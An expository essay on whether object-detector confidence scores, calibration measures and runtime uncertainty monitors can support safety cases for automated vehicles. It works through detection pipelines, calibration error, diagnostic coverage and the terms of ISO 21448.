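# Whether uncertainty estimates can carry weight in perception safety cases

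## Detectors, confidence scores and safety cases

An automated vehicle must work out what is around it before deciding how to move. It does much of this with an object detector, a machine-learning model that takes sensor data, such as a camera image, and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class ("person", "car", "truck") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The vehicle's planning software treats the boxes as the objects on the road, and steers and brakes accordingly.

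Detectors make mistakes, and developers want the vehicle to react when a mistake is likely. They often use an uncertainty monitor, which runs while the vehicle drives and raises an alarm when the confidence score, or another estimate of uncertainty, crosses a threshold. The vehicle can then slow down or stop. Developers who build such a monitor will want to cite it in the safety case, the structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. How much weight the monitor should carry depends on what the score measures, which depends on how the detector produces it.

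### One camera frame

Suppose a pedestrian is walking along an unlit road in fog as a car approaches. In one frame from the car's camera, the pedestrian is a patch about 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, barely darker than the grey around it.

The next step is easiest to follow in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), an older design that researchers still use for comparison. The network starts from candidate boxes. On an image of 1000 by 600 pixels, it places nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes at each position in a grid of about 60 by 40, or roughly 20,000 boxes in all. For each box, it computes an objectness score (how likely the box is to hold an object of any kind) and a correction that moves and stretches the box towards that object. Most of the boxes overlap heavily, so a first round of thinning reduces them to about 2,000. In use, the network passes at most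 300 of the highest-scoring boxes to its second stage.

The second stage processes the part of the image inside each candidate, adjusts the box again and computes a score for every class, plus one for "background". It usually does this with the softmax function, which exponentiates the network's raw outputs and divides each result by the sum of the results. A candidate on the pedestrian might score 0.35 for "person", 0.05 for "bicycle" and 0.60 for "background". The scores add up to 1, as probabilities should, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that they are not guaranteed to match how often the model is right. YOLO detectors skip the separate proposal stage and predict classes and boxes across the whole image in one pass. They are the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry, according to Jocher, Qiu and colleagues in *Ultralytics YOLO26*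 (2026).

A detector usually produces several candidate boxes for the same object, so it has to remove duplicates. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 40 by 100 pixels, offset sideways by 10 pixels, share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover, an IoU of 0.6. The standard procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats with the rest. In a face-finding example in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it reduces 60 raw detections to two. Jocher and colleagues report that most detectors based on convolutional networks still need this step, though some newer designs learn to return one box per object without it.

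A score threshold also removes boxes from the list, either before or after duplicates are removed. Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, studied a version of Faster R-CNN that removes duplicates, caps the list at 300 boxes and then drops every person box with a score below 0.4. That threshold removes the pedestrian's box, which scored 0.35. The planning software then receives an empty list, just as it would if the road were empty. *AegisBench* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in search-and-rescue drones, whose operators cannot tell from a lack of detections whether nobody is there or the system cannot see.

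### Correct boxes, false boxes and missed objects

Testers judge a detector against boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. They go through the detector's boxes from highest score to lowest and match each one to an unmatched real object of the same class if the IoU is at least 0.5. Matched boxes count as correct, and the rest count as false, whether they surround a bush, fit a real person poorly or repeat an earlier detection. Real objects left unmatched count as missed. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

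Zhou and Jia tested a detector on 319 images of crowds containing 7,246 annotated people. Its normal output matched 5,684 of them, a recall of 78%, and included 1,342 boxes that matched nobody. Zhou and Jia do not treat all of these boxes as real false alarms, since the count depends on the annotations. The detector missed 1,562 people, but it had computed usable boxes for a fair number of them and discarded them. When Zhou and Jia trained a better rule for choosing among the candidate boxes, the new output recovered 430 of the missed people but lost 110 whom the old one had found. For other missed objects, a detector may form no candidate at all, so those objects have no score.

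Lowering the confidence threshold recovers some missed objects but lets in more false detections. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this trade-off using a YOLO detector and a limit of 20% missed objects. A threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for the night images brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, probably too many for a vehicle to brake for them all and still be useful.

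Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime images, then tested them in other conditions (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*). One of the stronger models, YOLO11m, found 55% of the annotated people in clear daylight, 45% in fog and 36% at night. The clear images come from a different dataset than the rest, so fog and darkness may not explain the whole drop.

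Neither test set combines fog with night, the conditions on the pedestrian's road. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) combined them by editing road images and scored three detectors by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that falls with both false boxes and misses. In medium fog and the deepest darkness on their scale, the detector that did best on the unedited images fell from 0.782 to 0.643 and came last, while the one that did worst fell only from 0.699 to 0.667. These figures are for vehicles, not people, and edited images only approximate a real foggy night. Still, they are a reason not to choose a detector for such a road by its record in good weather.

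### Calibration

Scores would be very useful if developers could read them as probabilities. Taylor and colleagues give a simple rule for that case. Let λ be the number of false alarms that a developer would accept to avoid one missed object, and let p be the probability that a box is real. Dropping the box has an expected loss of λp and keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the detector should keep the box if p is at least 1/(1 + λ). With nine false alarms per miss, the threshold is 0.1, but the rule fails if p is wrong.

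Calibration is the property that makes this reading legitimate. A detector is calibrated if, for every score s,

P(correct given score s) = s.

In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) give the example that 90 of 100 boxes with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Calibration describes groups of boxes, since any single box, such as one around a pedestrian, is either right or wrong. It also depends on the matching rule, so *Beyond Classification* (2023) includes the minimum overlap (IoU) in its definition. A box with an IoU of 0.6 is correct if the minimum is 0.5 but false if it is 0.7, so the same scores can be calibrated under the first minimum and far too high under the second.

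Test sets rarely hold enough boxes with exactly the same score, so testers sort the boxes into bins by score and compare, within each bin, the mean score with the share of boxes that are correct. The binned calibration error (the literature calls it expected calibration error, or ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of boxes:

error = sum over bins of (boxes in bin ÷ all boxes) × |share correct − mean score|.

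Here is an invented example with 100 person boxes and three bins.

| Score range | Boxes | Mean score | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 50 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 20 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 30 | 0.90 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.030 |

The error is only 0.060, although the boxes with the highest scores, on which the vehicle relies most, are wrong twice as often as their scores imply. Low-scoring boxes can easily dilute this figure. If the detector also returns 900 boxes with a mean score of 0.01, of which nine are correct, the error drops to 0.006, but nothing has changed for any box on which the vehicle would act. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists a large number of near-zero scores as a known drawback of the measure and describes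 an alternative that gives every bin equal weight. In this example, adding the 900 boxes lowers the alternative only from 0.063 to 0.051.

An average over a whole image can also hide where the errors are. Küppers and colleagues found that one detector's calibration error grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb first appears. They therefore sort boxes by position and size as well as by score.

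None of these refinements accounts for missed objects. A missed object has no score, as Lane notes, so it never enters a bin. The table contains 41 correct boxes, so the detector missed nine pedestrians if the test images showed 50, and 359 if they showed 400, but the calibration error is 0.060 in both cases. In Mahin and colleagues' results, YOLO11m's calibration error over all four of its classes fell from 0.021 in clear daylight to 0.014 at night, while the share of people it found fell from 55% to 36%. Calibration can also get worse, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that it often breaks down under dataset shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it meets in use.

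### Two kinds of uncertainty

A detector's uncertainty about a pedestrian can come from the input or from the model. Fog, darkness and sensor noise remove information from the image that more training data cannot restore, and researchers call the resulting uncertainty aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, such as having few images of people on foggy nights, and adding more such images reduces it.

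The simplest estimate of uncertainty is the softmax score. Dropout sampling runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. An ensemble compares the outputs of several separately trained networks, and a network can also learn to output a variance for each box coordinate. Küppers and colleagues cite evidence that the more elaborate estimates also need calibrating. These estimates also mostly start from boxes the network has reported. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026), for instance, averages scores across an ensemble and assigns a score of 0 to any network that misses a box the others report. If no network reports a box, there are no scores to average.

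### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) cites ISO's definition of a claim, roughly a true-or-false statement that some property stays within stated limits. An example is "On unlit roads in fog, the vehicle hits pedestrians less often than a given rate." Evidence includes test results and analyses, and it usually concerns one component on one set of recordings. The argument has to connect that evidence to a claim about a whole vehicle on the road, with reasons why the evidence supports the claim.

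That explanation is often the weak part. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found safety cases that made claims about crash rates at the top and detector accuracy at the bottom, with no reasoning in between. Its own template starts with an upper bound on the probability of a crash caused by a perception error. It divides this bound among hazardous scenarios, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic, and then among the patterns of error that would lead to a crash in each. A pattern might be "misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames". Each step down is deductive, so if the lower claims hold, the upper one must too. The argument generalises from test results only at the bottom. Plain recall is too crude a measure here, because a miss that is harmless far from the car can be dangerous close to it.

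The assessor is a person or body, independent of the developers, that judges whether the safety case holds. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* adopts a scheme that separates three things an assessor can doubt. The context may be wrong, for example if the vehicle will meet thicker fog than the safety case assumes. The evidence may be poor, for example if the test images include hardly any pedestrians at night. The inference may fail even when the context and evidence are sound, for example if a developer offers a low calibration error as proof that the detector misses few people.

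Some of the vocabulary comes from ISO's road vehicle standards, described here from published accounts rather than the full texts, which ISO sells. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken camera or a software bug, while ISO 21448 deals with hazards from functional insufficiencies or foreseeable misuse. A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in specification or performance that can cause a hazard even when nothing is broken. The detector that scores the pedestrian at 0.35 has one because it is bad at finding people in low contrast, even though it works as its developers built it.

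A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns such a shortfall into hazardous behaviour, here the combination of fog and darkness. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes another case, in which a vehicle cannot predict what people hidden from its view will do and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in the hidden area. Whether a condition matters to the safety case depends on the operational design domain (ODD), which are the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. A developer can leave foggy, unlit roads out of the ODD, but then the vehicle needs a way to recognise that it has driven onto one.

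Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reports that ISO 21448 requires this risk to meet acceptance criteria at the vehicle level. A calibration error of 0.02 describes a detector, so a developer who cites it still has to show how the error affects the rate at which the vehicle hits people.

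## The argument from a confidence score to a safety claim

A developer who cites an uncertainty estimate in a safety case has to say what the estimate is for. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) points out that what counts as a "good" estimate depends on the requirement behind it, such as withholding the analysis of a CT scan unless the model is 99.5% certain, or helping a vehicle drive defensively. An estimate that is good enough for one use in an automated vehicle may be useless for another. These uses include showing developers where a detector is weak, raising an alarm while the vehicle drives, giving other software a probability to calculate with, and supporting a numerical claim about risk.

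### Four jobs for an uncertainty estimate

Finding weak spots during development is the least demanding use of uncertainty estimates. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, treat a pedestrian detected with low confidence as a sign of a possible weakness in the model, which developers should diagnose and fix, for instance by adding training data. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe a similar method that selects images for labelling when several plausible versions of a network disagree about them, because labelling those images will probably reduce the network's epistemic uncertainty. The scores only have to find problem images more often than random selection would, and a bad pick wastes some labelling time.

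Developers can't treat the images they find this way as a full list of weaknesses, though, because a detector can be confident and wrong. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), a protocol for testing pedestrian perception, uses a detector's output to pick candidate images, such as those with small or distant pedestrians. But it measures performance against a dataset's own annotations, because tags derived from one detector may share the failures of the detector under test.

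A runtime alarm works only if uncertainty is high when the detector makes a dangerous error, and early enough for the vehicle to respond. If the vehicle responds by deleting uncertain boxes, it removes false boxes but misses more real objects. In the LiDAR tests of *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, thresholds that still kept false boxes below 1% after conditions changed also discarded at least 71% of the correct boxes. The paper therefore calls for a second target, on missed objects, whenever a developer relies on such a threshold.

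Sensor fusion and planning software may need the scores to be numerically accurate. If a camera's detector reports 0.9 where 0.6 would be accurate, a fusion algorithm that weights sensors by their scores will give the camera too much weight. Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, calculate the safety envelope around a vehicle from the perception uncertainty and a limit on risk, so underestimating the uncertainty makes the envelope too small. Other planners may only need a score that separates familiar parts of an image from unfamiliar ones. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, gave a ground robot's controller a score for how familiar each part of an image was, and the robot hit far fewer unfamiliar obstacles than with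 a controller that lacked the score.

A numerical claim about risk is the most demanding job. Rueß and Burton sketch how an uncertainty estimate could enter one. Call perception faulty if it violates its safety specification. If faulty perception is the only possible cause of a safety failure, Bayes' rule reduces to

P(failure) = P(failure given faulty perception) × P(faulty perception).

They suggest that the last factor could come from the network's own uncertainty estimate. That estimate would have to be right on average over everything the vehicle meets, including objects the network misses, which have no score.

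### The alarm as an argument in four premises

The reasoning behind a runtime alarm is often informal: the scores are reliable, so a low score warns of an error, and the vehicle can then slow down before anyone is hurt. Stated in full, this argument has four premises, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. In testing, the scores match the error rates. The evidence is a calibration test on annotated images that the developers did not use for training.
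2. The match holds on the road. This takes annotated recordings from the conditions in the ODD, including rare ones such as fog at night, and a reason to believe that the recordings resemble what the vehicle will meet.
3. Every dangerous error comes with high uncertainty. Developers need a list of the errors that can lead to harm and a count of how many of each kind the monitor flags. Missed objects belong on that list.
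4. The vehicle reacts in time. The evidence comes from tests of the whole vehicle, on a track or in simulation, that measure the delay from the error to the alarm and from the alarm to a safe state.

A calibration result supports the claim that confidence scores match error rates, but it does not show which errors are dangerous. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes one way to identify dangerous errors by comparing two lists of actions: those that would be safe if the detector's picture of the road were true, and those that are safe according to a more accurate reference. The detector has created a potential risk if its list contains an action that the reference list lacks. Overlooking a car parked well away from the vehicle's path may change neither list, but overlooking a pedestrian in the fog ahead would add "keep driving"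 to the detector's list.

A monitor can have very little time to trigger braking. Salay and colleagues analysed a vehicle that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h with a LiDAR detector running at ten frames per second. The tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, loses the stopped car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames. In the worst case, five more frames without braking make a crash unavoidable. The alarm and the start of braking therefore have to fit within 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds, so a monitor that averages its scores over two seconds would be too slow. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same scenario and frame counts in a safety case for a monitor that checks for missed objects.

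### Calibration does not imply fault detection

The weakest step in the argument is inferring from calibration that dangerous errors come with high uncertainty. Suppose two detectors each report 10,000 boxes, 9,000 of them correct. Detector A gives every box the same score, while Detector B gives correct boxes a slightly higher score than wrong ones.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the 9,000 correct boxes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
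| Score of the 1,000 wrong boxes | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.41 |
| Wrong boxes that a threshold can single out | 0 | 1,000 |

Detector A scores every box 0.9, and 90% of its boxes are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. But any threshold flags either all of its boxes or none. Detector B scores its 9,000 correct boxes 0.6 and its 1,000 wrong ones 0.5. The gaps between score and accuracy are therefore 0.4 and 0.5, and their weighted average is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41. Detector B is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.55 flags all 1,000 errors and none of the correct boxes.

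For a numerical claim, the ranking reverses. Detector A's average score implies that 10% of its boxes are wrong, which is true, while Detector B's implies 41%. Developers can repair Detector B by replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.5 with 0, but relabelling cannot help Detector A because its scores hold no information about which boxes are wrong. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) makes the same point with a simulation of 10,000 predictions, in which two models have different calibration errors but detect mistakes equally well. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a network by rescaling its outputs, moves the threshold but does not change how well the network detects mistakes.

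Real models lie between these extremes, and calibrating them can make error detection worse. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers with several methods known to improve calibration and measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a ResNet110 network with ordinary training reached 90.8%. With label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme outputs, it reached 81.9%. None of the five calibration methods they compared beat ordinary training on AUROC on this dataset, for any of four network designs.

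These are classifiers, which give one answer per image, so the size of the effect may differ for object detectors. The same table also shows that AUROC alone can mislead. When Zhu and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of right answers, the ordinary network still let through 45.0% of the wrong ones and the label-smoothed network 44.8%. Label smoothing did no harm at that threshold, but a monitor would have caught only about 55% of the errors with either network. A developer who reported only the AUROC of 90.8% would make the monitor look much better to an assessor.

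*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) finds that many methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs also tend to make ordinary mistakes harder to detect. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disagrees in part, arguing that calibration can help to detect failures in certain tasks if developers choose the right technique. That is compatible with the two-detector example, where good calibration can accompany good error detection but doesn't have to.

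An uncertainty estimate that separates correct from wrong detections well is not enough for a safety claim, because a monitor uses one fixed threshold, and the share of wrong detections it accepts can change with conditions. In the LiDAR tests of *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, one estimate separated correct from wrong bounding boxes about as well in rain as in clear weather, with an AUROC of 0.856 against 0.844. Yet at a threshold chosen in clear weather, the average share of wrong boxes among those accepted rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. Wrong boxes were already more common in the rain recordings before the threshold was applied, and AUROC does not depend on how common they are.

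### Uncertainty as a fault detector

If neither calibration nor AUROC shows how many errors an alarm catches, developers could count the caught errors directly, as Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) recommend in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*. Writing from the car industry, they complained that researchers called uncertainty estimates essential for safety without explaining how the estimates would fit into safety engineering.

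Safety engineering distinguishes measures taken before release to prevent failures from mechanisms that handle failures in operation. Aravantinos and Schlicht classify uncertainty estimation as the second kind. It may let the vehicle notice a detector failure and avoid the consequences, but it does not make the detector fail less often. To build such a mechanism, engineers list the types of fault that could cause the unwanted failure, design a way to detect each one, and design a reaction.

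The list of errors has to come from the safety requirements of the particular system. "Missed object" is too coarse an entry, they argue, because missing a pedestrian and missing a bicycle may matter differently. Their examples include a missed pedestrian, a car mistaken for a pedestrian, a pedestrian mistaken for a car, and errors in an object's heading up to 5° or 10°, which may call for different levels of rigour. In their view, the list depends on what the detector is for, so it would be the same if engineers had written the detector as explicit rules.

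A fault is either present or absent, so the continuous uncertainty value matters only as a means of deciding which. Aravantinos and Schlicht therefore borrow a quantity from ISO 26262, which they cite in its 2011 edition: diagnostic coverage, the share of faults that a mechanism detects. For an uncertainty monitor,

diagnostic coverage = dangerous errors flagged ÷ all dangerous errors.

On Detector B, a threshold of 0.55 flags all the wrong boxes (100% coverage), while on Detector A no threshold flags any wrong boxes unless it flags every box. Once developers know the coverage, they can judge whether they can reach the required level of safety or need further measures.

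Aravantinos and Schlicht considered several ways to validate the uncertainty value itself and found problems with each. If two classifiers see the same pedestrian and report different uncertainties, there is no ground truth for deciding which is better. Statisticians estimate a distribution by repeating an experiment, but a network gives the same output each time for the same input. Sampling many variants of the network produces a spread of outputs, but that spread comes from the networks, so it provides no guarantee about the world. People could label the uncertainty by drawing margins around each box, which would help with blurred or low-resolution objects but not with gaps in the training data. Aravantinos and Schlicht judge it "most promising" to skip these questions, set thresholds for each type of fault, and use a test set to count the faults the monitor detects and those it misses.

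Henne, Schwaiger and Roscher made a similar comparison for image classifiers. They ranked uncertainty methods by the error that remained among high-confidence predictions and by the performance lost in reducing that error. Ensembles and networks trained to output their own confidence reduced the remaining error considerably, with a moderate loss of performance.

Counting faults is simpler than validating a probability, but it also has weaknesses. A monitor that raises an alarm in every frame has a coverage of 100%, so an assessor also needs the rate of false alarms. Coverage also depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of dangerous errors by day and 50% at night. If 90% of the errors in the test set happen by day, its measured coverage is 90.5%. On roads where half of the errors happen at night, it would be 72.5%. As with calibration, then, coverage measured in tests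 may not hold on the road.

The sample size is another obstacle. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* uses a standard bound for showing that a rate is at most α when the test data contain no failures at all:

n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α),

where n is the number of independent cases and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. Applied to coverage, the bound means that a developer who wants to show with 95% confidence that a monitor overlooks at most 1% of missed pedestrians needs at least 299 independent cases of missed pedestrians, and the monitor has to catch them all. Successive frames of the same pedestrian are not independent. For a rare condition such as fog at night, collecting 299 separate cases could take a very long time.

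The analogy with hardware also has limits. Engineers usually apply diagnostic coverage to random faults, such as a failing chip, whereas software fails systematically, giving the same wrong output for the same input. Aravantinos and Schlicht answer that a neural network's output can change when a pedestrian moves slightly in the image, and that engineers can't predict this any more than they can predict how a chip responds to tiny physical changes. They concede that calling such an error a "fault" is open to dispute. Perhaps a more serious difference is that an uncertainty score often comes from the network it monitors. Whatever causes the network to miss a pedestrian may also lead to a low uncertainty score at that spot.

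### Safety requirements on uncertainty itself

Czarnecki and Salay propose using uncertainty to measure how well perception performs, an idea they take from measurement science. An international guide to measurement treats accuracy as qualitative, because nobody knows the true value of the quantity, and recommends estimating uncertainty from what people can observe. Under their proposal, safety requirements limit the uncertainty of perception in each driving situation, according to the crash risk that a wrong perception would create.

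Their "perceptual uncertainty" is much broader than a detector's score. They name seven influences on it: how clearly developers have defined a concept such as "pedestrian", how well the training and test scenes cover the ODD, how hard the scene is to see, the properties of the sensors, labelling mistakes, the model, and differences between development and operation. The network's confidence falls under only one of these, the model. Accuracy on a test set is also evidence, which developers have to weigh together with the quality of that set.

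*Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, a set of 2019 slides by Czarnecki, gives examples of such requirements. The vehicle must determine whether something obstructs its lane, and how far away it is to within 5 cm, at an error level of 10⁻⁹ and at all times within the ODD. It must also distinguish a vehicle ahead from a static obstruction, but an error level of 10⁻⁴ for 90% of the time is enough. The looser requirement makes sense because perception passes the planner a set of credible states of the world instead of a single best guess, and the planner may choose only actions that are safe in all of them. If perception detects something in the lane but can't identify it, the vehicle can still stop, whereas it has no safe default if perception wrongly reports that the lane is clear.

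An alarm cannot support this kind of graded decision, because it reduces the estimate to a yes or a no. That is the best reason to put requirements on uncertainty itself, at least where planning software calculates with it. The main difficulty is proving that a system meets them. By the bound above, showing an error level of 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence would take about three billion independent cases without an error. Czarnecki concluded in 2019 that developers could not yet assure machine learning to the levels that collision avoidance requires, and saw its role as anticipating risks further ahead. He and Salay left open what evidence a safety case would need to support a claim about perceptual uncertainty.

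For a simple alarm, Aravantinos and Schlicht have the stronger argument, because a count of caught errors is the evidence the safety case needs. The two positions also differ less than they appear to, since both depend on tests against annotated data. When Salay, Czarnecki and others later built a numerical safety case, they placed the requirements on error rates they had counted themselves and did not use the detector's scores.

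### A numerical claim without scores

For example, in a case study by Salay and colleagues, a LiDAR detector missed the car directly ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. After allowing for sampling error, they carried forward rates of 6.7% and 11.0%. The rate for crowded scenes ended up higher only because it came from so few frames.

An approach to a stopped car lasts at most 55 frames, and at least 14 misses are necessary for a crash. If each frame is an independent trial with miss rate p, then

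P(at least 14 misses) = sum over k from 14 to 55 of C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. This gives about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 500 for crowded ones. Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the bound is about 1 crash in 10,000 approaches, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the crowded scenes. With one approach every 500 metres, Salay and colleagues arrive at a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

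The vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour, so even that small bound would allow one crash in about 125 hours of driving. The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes a stopped car at every intersection and treats any 14 misses as a crash. But it may be far too optimistic in treating frames as independent, since Salay and colleagues note that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably go on missing it. If all the misses in ordinary scenes came from such cars, the detector would overlook the car throughout about 5% of approaches, and the figure of 1 in 87,000 would be too low by a factor of more than 4,000.

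## What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 let a monitor claim

Salay and colleagues chose which error rates to count. A developer who wants to claim conformity with a standard has less freedom, because the monitor has to fit the standard's terms. The most relevant ISO documents here are ISO 21448, which covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles.

ISO sells both documents, but parts of them are public. ISO has released the contents list, introduction, scope and definitions of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), but only the contents list and introduction of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Anyone can therefore quote the ISO 21448 definitions directly, but people who haven't bought the documents know most other clauses only by their titles or from published accounts.

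### Four areas of driving scenarios

Clause 4.2.2 of ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Only the clause's title is public, but ISO's 2021 draft calls known hazardous scenarios Area 2 and unknown hazardous scenarios Area 3. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
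|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Area 2: the detector misses pedestrians in fog on unlit roads | Area 3: the detector misses people in front of a type of mural that nobody has tested |
| Not hazardous | Area 1: the detector finds pedestrians in daylight | Area 4: an odd load on a lorry, which the detector handles correctly |

The titles of the later clauses suggest how a scenario moves between these areas. Under clause 7, engineers look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. They might find that the detector scores people below its threshold when contrast is low, and that fog at night triggers this. They then estimate whether the vehicle's response is acceptable. If it isn't, clause 8 covers changes to the function, and clause 10 covers testing whether the residual risk from known scenarios is now acceptable. A successful change moves the scenario from Area 2 to Area 1. Clause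 11 deals with the risk from scenarios nobody has thought of, and clause 13 with what happens after the vehicle goes on sale.

Under the public definitions in ISO 21448, an acceptance criterion states when the risk no longer counts as unreasonable. ISO's example is one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met", such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours. ISO does not specify X or Y. Patel and Jung, who cite the full text in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, report that ISO 21448 also uses "performance targets" for single elements such as a sensor, without defining the term.

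An uncertainty monitor would need a performance target, which the developer has to derive. Suppose the acceptance criterion allows one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million kilometres on unlit roads, and the vehicle meets a pedestrian in its path once every 1,000 kilometres. That makes 10,000 encounters for each permitted collision. If the detector dangerously misses the pedestrian in 1% of encounters, the monitor and the vehicle's reaction must together keep 99 of those 100 misses from becoming collisions. This calculation doesn't use the detector's calibration error.

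### A monitor as a safety measure

Clause 8.3 of ISO 21448 has subclauses on modifying the system, restricting the function, handing over authority and dealing with foreseeable misuse. An alarm fits best under restriction and handover. A vehicle might limit its speed when uncertainty stays high for a minute, or ask a person to take over.

The definitions offer firmer support than these titles. They describe a fallback as a response by the driver or the automation after a failure, the "detection of a functional insufficiency" or the detection of potentially hazardous behaviour. The response is either to carry on driving or to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop. A monitor that registers a drop in the detector's performance in fog could provide the detection of an insufficiency. A developer can therefore cite the text of ISO 21448 for the idea that an alarm may start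 a fallback, but not as evidence of how well a given alarm does so.

At level 3 automation, a user performs the fallback and must be able to take over within a time that suits the other activities the developers allow. At level 4, the system performs the fallback alone. Handover to a user therefore suits conditions that develop slowly, such as thickening fog. It would not help in the scenario Salay and colleagues analysed, in which a vehicle approaches a stopped car and the alarm and the start of braking have to fit within 1.4 seconds.

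ISO calls an insufficiency "multiple-point" if it leads to hazardous behaviour only in conjunction with insufficiencies of other elements. With a monitor in place, the missed pedestrian fits this definition, because the detector has to miss the person and the monitor has to fail to flag the error. In an example in the standard, one triggering condition makes a driving assistant steer wrongly, another makes a camera miss the driver's inattention, and harm requires both. A monitor that reads the detector's own scores gives less protection because it can fail together with the detector. A developer who multiplies the two failure rates as if they were independent will probably get a figure that is much too low.

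### A monitor as a source of leads

Alarms can also help find unknown triggering conditions. The introduction to ISO 21448 gives field monitoring of incidents as an example of an operation-phase measure, and clause 13 has a subclause on topics for observation. A fleet could store the frames that set off the alarm, and engineers could look for what those frames have in common. If many show people in front of murals, an unknown scenario has become a known one, and the work under clauses 7 and 8 can start.

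Like picking images during development, this use needs neither calibrated scores nor high coverage, but developers can't estimate the residual risk from unknown scenarios from the stored alarms alone. If engineers review 1,000 alarms and find 40 dangerous errors, they still know nothing about the errors that raised no alarm, so even a low number of alarms doesn't show that unknown scenarios are rare. To estimate the residual risk, developers would also have to review a random sample of the frames without alarms.

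### Why hardware coverage figures do not carry over

Aravantinos and Schlicht took the idea of diagnostic coverage from ISO 26262, and it is tempting to take its numbers as well. For hardware, the calculation is simple. If a component fails dangerously at a rate λ and a check catches a share c of those failures, the rate that remains is

λ × (1 − c).

If a memory chip fails dangerously 100 times per billion hours (λ) and the check catches 99% of those failures (c), one failure per billion hours goes undetected. Engineers can estimate λ from component data and list the ways the chip can fail. c hardly depends on what the camera sees.

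For a detector, λ and c both change with the road and the weather. A high hardware figure shows that a broken processor will probably be noticed, but it doesn't cover errors made while the processor is working correctly, such as when the detector misses an object with high confidence.

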